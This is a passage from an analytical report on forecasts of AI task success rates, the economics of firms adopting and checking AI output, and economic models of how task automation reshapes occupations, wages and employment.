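Careless grading may also have made progress look slower than it was. Across all 41 models, the yearly gain was 0.414 among graders who passed every attention check and 0.336 among those who failed one. Random scoring mistakes make good and bad models look more alike, which would explain the difference. If the careful graders also made some random mistakes, the true trend is steeper than the one in the equation.

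A grader who wrongly rejects one good answer in 20 would give even a perfect model a measured success rate of only 95%. Some scenarios may also be so ambiguous that competent people disagree about which answers are usable. Success rates measured this way may therefore never reach 99%, by the date in the table or later, however much AI improves.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the curve matters most at high success rates. They repeated the projection with another standard curve, the complementary log-log, and got similar results. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both curves assume that the failure rate near the top keeps falling by a constant fraction each year. Neither allows for persistent failures, such as rare cases that AI keeps getting wrong for a decade. A curve that did might fit the observed range from 44% to 78% just as well and never reach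 99%.

Researchers disagree about which curve to use when extrapolating METR's data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, much as exam boards do for questions and students. Four curves fitted past progress about equally well but gave different dates for when AI would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person a month. The average estimate was September 2028 with steady exponential growth in task length, and November 2027 with one form of accelerating growth. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the same two curves gave July 2032 and December 2029. With another of the four curves, which levels off, AI almost never reached a 50% chance at either task length.

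The reanalysis also separates two meanings of an 80% success rate. A model may succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The second is harder to reach because very difficult tasks pull the average down. Under steady growth, AI would reach 80% on month-long tasks in February 2029 by the first meaning and in October 2030 by the second. The size of this gap is uncertain, since a statistician who works with METR used a similar method and got considerably longer 80% horizons. The second meaning is the relevant one for a firm that hands over a whole stream of work, and the MIT success rates already use it because they average over easy and hard tasks.

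Others think the slowdown has begun. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, split progress into the abilities of base models and the gains from training them to reason at length. They put the turning point for base models just after September 2024, expected the one for reasoning in the near future, and predicted a plateau after that. A related conference paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), says the argument is meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous forecast. The warning about extrapolation is sound, but the predicted plateau is harder to defend because METR's chart still showed an exponential rise when it ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nguyen and Fithian criticize how METR measures task difficulty but do not challenge that growth.

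Nguyen and Fithian cast doubt on the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. They found that METR's 2- to 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of those tested so far. Their objection would seriously weaken a forecast based mainly on task length. It matters less for the MIT dates, which depend only slightly on length and almost entirely on whether the yearly gain stays at 0.41.

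### Whether the projection is an upper bound

Mertens and colleagues regard their projection as an upper bound on the speed of progress. Developers have already increased the computing power behind frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and continuing at that rate may become too expensive. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and chips are approaching physical limits. If these constraints slow progress, the yearly gain will shrink and every date in the table will move later.

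In November 2026, forecasters who follow the leading AI companies moved sharply in the other direction. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. Its latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI could come as early as 2027.

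These forecasts are incompatible with the MIT trend. For the start of 2028, the equation gives a success rate of 86% on the median text task by the lowest passing standard, which requires only a barely usable answer (own calculation). An AI that failed to meet that standard one time in seven could not automate all white-collar work.

The disagreement is about what happens after the MIT sample ends. Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has recently been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, it is wrong to assume a constant yearly gain, and data from before September 2025 could not have shown this.

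There are good reasons not to replace the MIT trend outright with these forecasts. METR's estimate has a wide range and concerns a single company. Faster AI research may not necessarily bring equally fast gains in writing training plans or hotel rosters. The forecasters' own views have also been unstable. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had earlier found measured progress running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

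But cautious forecasts have also been inaccurate recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

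The table shows how the median task's dates would change if the yearly gain doubled or halved at the start of 2027 (own calculations). Both scenarios are invented to show how sensitive the dates are to that gain.

| Required success rate | Trend continues | Yearly gain doubles | Yearly gain halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | December 2028 | December 2027 | November 2030 |
| 95% | October 2030 | November 2028 | July 2034 |
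| 99% | October 2034 | November 2030 | July 2042 |

For a use that requires a 90% success rate, the scenarios differ by about three years, which is still narrow enough for planning, but at 99% they differ by almost 12 years. Given the evidence of acceleration, the MIT projection makes more sense as a middle case than as an upper bound.

A deliberate slowdown would also change the forecast, because trends fitted to past models can't account for decisions to slow development. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, lists a November report that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns. It also lists a report that OpenAI had joined Anthropic's call for slower development without committing to concrete measures.

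### Newer models on real work

Two benchmarks could be used to check the trend after August 2025. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI output with professionals' work across a range of occupations, and the Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Scores on either benchmark would be hard to place on the MIT curve anyway, because matching a professional is a higher standard than being minimally usable, and finishing a freelance project requires much more than a short written answer.

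Epoch AI has more recent results from testing models on its own staff's work. The tasks include planning research projects and designing graphics, and the models must gather context and use tools. When one Epoch researcher made an earlier attempt to automate his own job, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) then reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

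The MIT equation gives a 79% success rate for the median task in October 2026 (own calculation), so Epoch's 65% looks like a shortfall. The true gap is probably larger, because Epoch's score is the share of its grading criteria that a model satisfied, and work that meets two-thirds of them can still be unusable. The best model scored only 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of high-value expert work such as chip design, finance and law.

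These low scores indicate how well AI does harder and less tidy work, but not how fast it is improving. Scores on a test can start far below the MIT curve and still catch up quickly, as they did on FrontierMath, where they rose about 14 times as fast as the MIT trend. As of late 2026, the crossing dates in the first table are probably too early for work that requires finding the relevant facts and using software, but nobody can say by how much until the same tests have been run on several generations of models.

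## When a firm gains by handing a task to AI

Saccocio and Thompson pointed out in November 2026 that a two-thirds success rate can mean AI always succeeds on some tasks or sometimes succeeds on each. In the second case, people have to look for the failures as well as redo them. This delays the firm's adoption point, when giving a task to AI, including all checking and correction, costs less than giving it to a worker.

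A firm may gain from using AI even if someone has to check its work, so the adoption point can come well before the crossing date, which is when AI becomes reliable enough to use unchecked. It can also come well after that date if the system is expensive to set up.

### Two meanings of a 70% success rate

In an invented example, AI succeeds on 70% of a firm's tasks, about the success rate the MIT trend gives for the median task in late August 2025. If the firm knows which 70% AI handles, people do the other 30% of the work. If any output may be wrong, people have to check everything and redo the failures, so they spend the checking time plus 30% of the time the work used to take. If checking takes 20% of the original time, people spend half as much time as before. If it takes 70%, the firm saves no human time.

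The table repeats the calculation for a 94% success rate, which the median task would reach in spring 2030 if the trend continues (own calculations).

| Human time remaining | 70% success | 94% success |
|---|---|---|
| Firm knows which tasks AI handles | 30% | 6% |
| Any output may be wrong; checking takes 20% | 50% | 26% |
| Any output may be wrong; checking takes 70% | 100% | 76% |

When any output may be wrong, the share of human time saved is AI's success rate minus the share spent checking. If checking takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task, the firm gains once AI succeeds more than 20% of the time, even if it would need a 99% success rate to stop checking. Checking time also limits the gains from better AI. Raising the success rate from 70% to 94% cuts the remaining human time by four-fifths if the firm knows which tasks it can safely leave unchecked, but by only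 about a quarter if checking is slow.

The example understates the firm's gain because many failed answers need only editing. But it also overstates the gain by assuming that people catch every error and that the checker earns no more than the person who used to do the work. If a manager on twice the pay does the checking, 20% of the original time costs 40% of the original wages.

OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for real professional tasks in *GDPval*. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27% of that, to review an AI version. Graders preferred GPT-5's version to the expert's 39% of the time. If experts review every AI version and redo the rest from scratch, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed them down. o4-mini roughly broke even because its win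 rate of 29% was just above the 27% of task time needed for review.

When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar," so the true gain could be well above 1.12. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that it couldn't exceed about 3.6, because the expert spends 109 minutes on review even if every draft is perfect. Newer models should bring firms closer to that limit, but raising it would require faster review.

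A firm would do better to find out which tasks AI handles every time. Repeated attempts by one system at the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail, which is some evidence that such tasks exist. But it is easy to misidentify them. Suppose AI's true success rate is 80% on every task, and a firm tries each task ten times and trusts AI wherever at least nine attempts succeed. Lijo shows that about 38% of the tasks would pass by luck alone, with an apparent success rate of 93%. The firm would then stop checking work that is wrong one time in five. It can avoid this by retesting the selected tasks with new attempts.

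### When checking stops paying

Whether to check at all depends on what an undetected error costs. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. A worker who wants to minimize total time, including time lost to errors later, should stop checking once the share of faulty outputs falls below

q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time to find an error, R is the time to fix it, and c is the time lost if nobody catches it. In Lijo's example these are 5 minutes, 10 minutes and ten hours, which gives a cutoff of 0.85% and so a required success rate of about 99.15%. The median task reaches that rate in early 2035 on the MIT trend. If an undetected error loses the firm only one hour, the required rate is 90%, and the median task reaches it in December 2028 (own calculations). Two firms that do the same task with the same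 model can therefore reach their required rates six years apart.

Until AI reaches the cutoff, the best checking time falls slowly as AI improves. In this model it is κ · ln(q/q†), where q is the current share of faulty outputs. With the ten-hour error cost, cutting the failure rate by four-fifths, from 30% to 6%, reduces checking by less than half, from about 18 minutes per output to 10 (own calculation). The logarithm depends on the assumed search pattern, and Lijo found that it doesn't hold for other plausible patterns.

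The firm also has to establish the AI's error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. An office that does the task twice a week would need more than three years to collect that many (own calculation), and would arguably have to start again whenever it switched models.

Firms can also stop checking too early and, if they look only at hours worked, mistake the result for a gain. Lijo reanalyzes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting finished in 26 minutes on average, compared with 38 for those without AI. But only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. AI was worth using here only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix later.

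Firms might lower the cost of checking AI's work by having AI review it. Lijo tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer of short financial briefs, some with one planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The test covered one model and one kind of document, but it suggests that a firm needs a good estimate of how often the drafts are wrong before it can hand the checking to AI too.

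### Liability and regulation

Legal liability makes an undetected error more expensive, which raises the required success rate. This cost is hard to judge from an average success rate, because a few failures can cause most of the damage. Experts judged that roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts in the OpenAI study would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved leave out the cost of such mistakes.

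Regulation can be a firmer limit. If a rule requires a qualified person to review every output, the firm has to keep paying for that review however good AI becomes, though it may still gain from using AI. Mertens and colleagues add that rules may also keep a firm from giving a model the information it needs for a task.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, try to build such limits into automation scores for 923 occupations. They had four language models rate 2,087 work activities on whether AI could do them and on the harm a failure could cause. They capped the automation score at 0.3 where a failure could lead to serious litigation and set it to zero where a failure could injure or kill someone. These caps are assumptions, so the resulting low scores for high-stakes care work aren't evidence that liability prevents automation.

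Their survey of 31 experts is more informative. For the activities where the four models' risk ratings differed most, the average rating was 2.86 out of 5 from experts in law, ethics and management, 2.69 from technologists and 2.51 from the models. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that the people accountable for failures will keep insisting on checks for longer than technical forecasts imply.

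### Fixed costs and scale

A firm has to pay to set up an AI system before it can save anything. Thompson and Saccocio say this fixed cost is why their group's 2024 study found only 23% of vision-task wages worth automating. A system that checks ingredients for spoilage costs about as much to build for a corner bakery as for a factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year, but only the factory saves enough labor to cover the cost.

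An invented example shows how fixed costs interact with the success rate. A task takes an hour of labor that costs $40, checking takes 20% of that time, and setting up the AI costs $10,000. At a 70% success rate, the firm saves $20 per task and must do the task 500 times to recover the set-up cost. At 94%, it saves $29.60 per task and needs 338 repetitions. Halving the set-up cost while the success rate stays at 70% would reduce the number further, to 250. For a firm that does the task 300 times before the system needs replacing, a cheaper set-up would bring adoption sooner than several years of progress in AI would.

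Language models lower the entry cost because developers sell the same general model to everyone and charge by the amount of text. Running one already costs very little for much professional work. In the OpenAI study, the expert's time for a task cost $361 and the review cost $86, while running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar (own calculation from the published ratio).

The remaining cost is fitting the model to the firm. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customizing it for a particular use. Developers can spread the training cost over all their customers, but each firm has to bear much of the customization cost. Mertens and colleagues expect these "last-mile" costs to hold back smaller firms in particular. Part of customizing a model is supplying context. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened their prompts to 42% of the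 original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

A later paper, *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026), estimates how long computer vision takes to spread from large firms to small ones. It combines fixed costs for each task with the falling price of computing, and projects that computer vision will reach 23% of firms, accounting for 60% of employment, by 2035. (This 23% is unrelated to the 23% of wages in the earlier study.) Differences in scale explain about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's cost advantage over workers. An earlier version of the paper's abstract put the share at roughly three-quarters, so the exact number isn't settled, but scale explains most of the variation in both versions.

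These projections are for computer vision, but the same mechanism applies to language models. Even if AI reached a given success rate on a task everywhere on the same day, the firms that do the task most often would adopt it first.

### Automating part of a task

A firm can also hand over only part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ask when this is cheaper than full automation, again for computer vision. In their model a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and its total cost is

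cost = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] · W + K

W is what the task costs when people do all of it, δ is the share of the task that depends on vision, r is the share of that visual work the AI takes over, and K is the cost of the AI. Higher accuracy raises both r and K. Each gain in accuracy takes more data and computing power than the last, so K rises more and more steeply. A firm should stop improving the system when the next gain would cost more than the labor it saves, and leave the rest of the work to people.

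To estimate r and K, the researchers measured how accuracy improved as they gave vision models more data and training. They surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the occupations about how often workers make mistakes, and used that error rate as the standard AI has to meet. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgments each task involves and how many categories a worker must tell apart. The analysis covers 420 tasks in 263 occupations.

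The results depend almost entirely on who shares the system. Each figure is a share of the pay for visual work that AI could technically do.

| | Fully automated | Partly automated | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy shares one system per task | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Even with full sharing, the total comes to less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

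The number of categories in a visual task also matters. If firms within an industry share systems, AI takes over about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation, because most of their visual tasks involve ten categories or fewer. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, but these involve more than 250 categories. AI takes over less than half of that time and fully automates none of their tasks.

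Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this for firms that build their own systems, but when firms share a system, full automation dominates. Language models are already shared. Whether office work follows the first row of the table or the second probably depends on how much customization each firm still has to do itself.

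The model also has no separate cost for checking the AI's work. It assumes that people can pick up exactly where the AI leaves off, which is the favorable meaning of a 70% success rate. If firms had to check every output for errors, some of the automation that looks worthwhile in the table would no longer pay.

### Predicting where workers use AI

If costs matter this much, measures of capability alone should predict adoption poorly, and recent surveys find that they do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a representative sample of US workers how they use AI at work. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks, but far from all.

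*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) finds a similarly weak relationship in a representative survey of German employees and proposes a better predictor. Exposure measures how well AI can do a task, which is its absolute advantage. The paper's index measures comparative advantage by also accounting for what the AI costs to use and how much the worker produces relative to pay. For example, two translators might each earn $30 an hour, while one produces work worth $60 an hour and the other $35. AI that translates equally well for both employers would be more attractive to the less productive translator's employer, although the exposure score for translation is the same.

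To build the index, the researchers estimate how productive workers are at each task relative to their wages and convert existing exposure scores into a measure of AI's productivity. They then infer what AI costs to use on each task from where people have already adopted it. If workers rarely use AI for a task that it should do well and cheaply, the researchers attribute the low use to hidden costs, which could include checking or set-up. The index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The index and the exposure scores differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

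The comparison with 14% makes the index look somewhat better than it is, because one of its inputs comes from adoption itself. A good fit to current use doesn't show that the index would have predicted that use in advance, and the inferred costs will go out of date as prices fall and products improve. The survey also records whether workers use AI at all, even for a first draft or a second opinion, and not whether their employer has handed over a whole task, which is probably rarer.

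Even so, a gap this large is a serious problem for forecasts that infer adoption directly from capability. The MIT success rates may predict adoption better than exposure scores do, since they come from graded work, but they don't measure wages, checking costs or how often a firm does a task. On the MIT trend, tasks of very different lengths reach the same success rate within a few years of each other, but the dates when firms adopt AI for them could be much further apart, and in a different order. Forecasters trying to predict which occupations will use AI first would probably learn more from the cost of a mistake and the volume of work in each occupation than from a more precise success rate.

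## Why steady gains on tasks can change occupations suddenly

A firm that hands one task to AI usually still employs the person who used to do it. An occupation changes only at the occupation threshold, the point where employers redesign the job or cut the number of people doing it. AI's success rates on single tasks can rise for years without an occupation reaching this threshold, and then a further gain of a few percentage points can be enough to reach it.

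### Adding up tasks

The simplest way to estimate how automating tasks will affect jobs is to add up how much of the work AI can do. By this method, if AI can do 40% of the work of ten claims handlers, six of them will be enough. Imas objects in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this treats tasks as separable, meaning that automating one has no effect on how well the worker does the others. The method also assumes that customers will buy no more than before and that the remaining work will stay in the same job.

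Demand alone can reverse the forecast. If AI halves both the labor needed for each unit of a service and its price, employment changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand (how strongly purchases respond to price). Employment falls by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 41% if it is 1.5 (own calculations).

Team size also affects when jobs are cut. Ten people who do identical work can manage with nine once AI saves each of them 10% of their time, but an office with a single bookkeeper needs that person until there is almost no bookkeeping left to do.

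Imas adds that firms try harder to automate jobs with few tasks. A $10 million system saves the entire wage if it takes over the last human task in a job, but much less if the worker still has 19 other tasks. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. The effect of automating a task depends on what the worker still has to do, so there is no fixed share of automated tasks at which an occupation crosses the threshold.

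### Tasks that multiply

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one badly done task spoils the product however well the others are done. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to jobs that machines can partly take over.

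In the version that Imas sets out, a worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. The firm can instead rent a machine that does a task at quality θ for a cost r. When machines do k of the tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining ones, and output is

θᵏ · (a·h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is more than the worker produced alone if θ exceeds the worker's original quality multiplied by ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k). In a job with four tasks, a machine that takes over one of them raises output if its quality is more than about 42% of the worker's (own calculation), because the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. Pay can also rise, because the worker's time now produces more and employers will typically pay more for it.

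The model also explains why firms may adopt AI for several tasks at once. In an invented example, a worker with four tasks produces output worth $100 a day, and a machine costs $145 a day for each task it does. The table shows the value of the output minus the cost of the machines.

| Machine quality, compared with the worker's original quality | No tasks automated | One task | Two tasks | Three tasks |
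|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | $100 | $87 | $94 | −$59 |
| 100% | $100 | $92 | $110 | −$35 |

When machine quality rises from 98% to 100%, the firm's best choice goes from automating none of the job's four tasks to automating two, with no stage at which automating just one is best. The second machine is worth more than the first because it frees time for a worker who is already producing more.

These numbers exaggerate the effect, since few people do a task twice as well when they have twice as long. If extra time adds little, pay rises less and there is less advantage to automating tasks together. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) treats workers' ability to shift effort between tasks as a quantity that varies between jobs, and notes that most models assume workers can shift effort freely. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast on Kremer's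 theory, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a basketball player who can't trade his extra height for agility when height no longer matters in the game.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, but that holds only while some essential task still needs a person. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers whose work was 90% automated might serve more clients and serve them better, or there might be fewer lawyers. He also warns that the effect on pay becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible option. A worker may become steadily more valuable until a machine can do the last essential task, so rising pay in an exposed occupation is poor evidence that the jobs are safe.

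### One check for several steps

AI can also take over tasks in groups because of the way people check its work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. But a firm can give AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have someone check only the final output. For example, a data scientist might ask AI to find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, then check only the report.

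A longer chain reduces the number of human checks but is more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed. In the model, the AI repeats a failed chain from the start until the output passes the check. The expected human time for a chain is therefore the time for one check divided by the chance that the chain succeeds.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take ten minutes by hand. AI succeeds at each step with probability p, and one check takes six minutes. A chain of n AI steps with a single check at the end then takes an average of 6/pⁿ minutes, including retries. The table shows the fastest arrangement at four success rates.

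| Success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Steps done by hand | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | Everything by hand | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 56% | Two chains of two steps, one step by hand | 1 | 48 minutes |
| 65% | A chain of two and a chain of three | 0 | 36 minutes |
| 76% | One chain of five | 0 | 24 minutes |

At a 54% success rate on each step, a chain of two steps takes 20.6 minutes with AI, compared with 20 minutes by hand. At 56% it takes 19.1 minutes, so the firm hands over four of the five steps to AI. None of those steps would be worth handing over separately, because a single step still takes 10.7 minutes with AI and 10 by hand. If success rates on the steps rose as fast as in the MIT data, the move from 54% to 56% would take about ten weeks (own calculation).

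The worker's day changes completely, but the firm saves less than two minutes in 50. Few managers would reorganize a team for that, so the cost of reorganizing delays the change and makes it bigger. If this firm waited until a new arrangement saved ten minutes, it would reorganize when the success rate reached about 62.5%, and would then go from five manual steps to none (own calculation).

Demirer and colleagues give an example in which a firm hands AI a step that it completes successfully only 30% of the time and that a person could do in less time. But the step sits between a time-consuming one that AI does reliably and an easy one. Handing all three to AI takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if the firm assigns each step separately to whichever of the two does it faster.

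The order of a job's steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. If the easy steps are next to each other, the firm gives both to AI. If they alternate with the hard ones, it doesn't use AI at all. The job's exposure score and AI's average success rate would be the same in both cases.

Several of the model's assumptions favor AI. The checker notices every failure, and checking a long chain's output takes no longer than checking a short one's, though Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining can still be worthwhile if each extra step adds a little checking time. More seriously, every new attempt in the model has an independent chance of success, whereas repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail. Real firms would therefore waste many of their retries and need higher success rates than those in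 the table.

To test the model, the researchers combined human ratings of AI exposure with Anthropic's data on which tasks people use AI for. O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so they used a catalogue of business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in order, and separately had a language model order each occupation's O*NET tasks. In both datasets, AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance.

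Demirer and colleagues also compared similar steps in different workflows, and found that AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the steps next to it. So the clustering probably isn't only a result of neighboring steps being alike and AI being good at similar things. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work when those steps were more scattered. This is decent evidence that a step's neighbors affect whether firms automate it. It doesn't show that firms reorganize suddenly as AI improves, because the data don't follow firms over time.

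### Replacement within firms and between them

The displacement described so far happens within firms that stay in business and change only how they work. People can also lose their jobs when a competitor with almost no employees drives their employer out of business. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, work out when each kind of displacement occurs, using a model in which people and copies of an AI system form competing firms.

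The answer depends on whether mixed teams outperform separate ones. Let ā(λ) be the output per member of the best firm in which a share λ of the members are human and the rest are copies of the AI. If people and AI have complementary strengths, ā is highest for some mixture and its graph bends downward (it is concave). Firms then employ both, and as AI improves they reduce the human share continuously. If mixing brings no such advantage and the graph bends upward (it is convex), firms are either all human or all AI. In an economy where some AI-only firms already operate, people keep their jobs as long as

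ā(1)/w > ā(0)/r

Here w is the lowest wage people will accept and r is the cost of running one copy of the AI. The left side is what an all-human firm produces for each dollar it spends, and the right side is the same figure for an all-AI firm. Once the right side is even slightly larger, every all-human firm closes.

Imas and colleagues illustrate both cases with a small economy of coders, writers and coordinators. In one run, AI gets better at coding and writing, and a mixed firm cuts its specialists smoothly from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another, AI gets better at coordination, the ability to work productively in a large group. When its coordination score reaches about 0.85, the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero.

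"Gradual" here means that employment changes continuously as AI ability rises, but the change could still be fast. In the smooth case, the last specialist leaves by the time AI's skill score has risen from 3 to about 3.3, an improvement of no more than 10%. An economy can also move from one case to the other. If better AI coordination turns the graph from concave to convex, employment declines slowly at first and then collapses, so a forecast that extended the slow decline would be badly wrong.

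Imas and colleagues stress that these are results of a model, not forecasts. The collapse is total partly because the human firms all face the same costs. If their costs were instead spread evenly between $80 and $120 per unit of output, and AI firms' costs fell by 10% a year, the closures would take almost four years (own calculation). The collapse also depends on many copies of an AI system being able to run a business together. The MIT study didn't measure this ability; its graders scored single answers. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, so AI may not replace firms in this way soon, even where it has high success rates on individual tasks.

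### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

An occupation can also change greatly without shrinking. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two clerical jobs that looked likely to disappear when computers took over routine work. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their numbers grew 175%.

They attribute this to computers taking over different parts of the two jobs. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic, which left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. In warehouses, scanners and inventory systems did the tracking and pricing calculations that had once required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking shelves, which many more people could do. If satellite navigation finds the route, taxi driving changes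 in the same direction as warehouse work, because people who don't know the city can take the job.

The same task can be the hard part of one job and the easy part of another. Proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant but routine for a professor. AI that proofreads well would let more people do the assistant's job, while expert work would make up a larger share of the professor's. Someone who only proofreads has no other tasks to turn to, which is the danger Imas sees in jobs with few tasks.

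Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018, measuring expertise by how specialized the vocabulary in task descriptions was. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and jobs. Vocabulary is an indirect measure of skill, and most of the period predates language models, so the 18% may not carry over to AI. But the study shows that automation can move wages and employment in opposite directions, which a single score for "disruption" would hide.

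The direction can also reverse within one occupation. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems first made warehouse work less skilled, while its newer robots may leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. A forecaster therefore needs to know which tasks AI will take over first. The MIT study is little help here because it sorts tasks by duration, not by the expertise they require.

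### What smooths the change

The chaining example describes one employer, which reorganizes at a particular success rate. Other employers have different workflows and checking times, so they would reorganize at different points. If one check took between five and eight minutes, depending on the firm, firms would start using AI at success rates between 50% and 63%. At the MIT pace, their start dates would be spread over about 16 months (own calculation). Differences in scale and set-up costs would spread them further.

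A change can therefore be abrupt at one company and hardly visible in a national occupation. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) describes Jack Dorsey's announcement that Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. An employer's announcement doesn't prove that AI was the whole reason, but even if it was, a cut of more than 40% at one firm would barely change total employment among the millions of people who do similar work.

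This averaging works only if firms change at different times. Firms may change together more with AI than they did with earlier technologies, because they can all buy the same few models and get each new release at the same time. Many occupations could also approach their thresholds in the same period, because the crossing dates on the MIT trend are close together.

Firms can also redesign a job before they cut it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how employers decide which tasks to group into one job. Combining easy tasks with hard ones wastes expensive time, but splitting them forces the next worker to reconstruct what the last one did. As technology improves, the boundaries between jobs usually shift smoothly. They jump when the number of separate jobs changes, or when a machine has standardized interfaces that make it easy to pass work to and from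 it. Companies are working hard to connect AI models to ordinary office software, so such interfaces may well become common.

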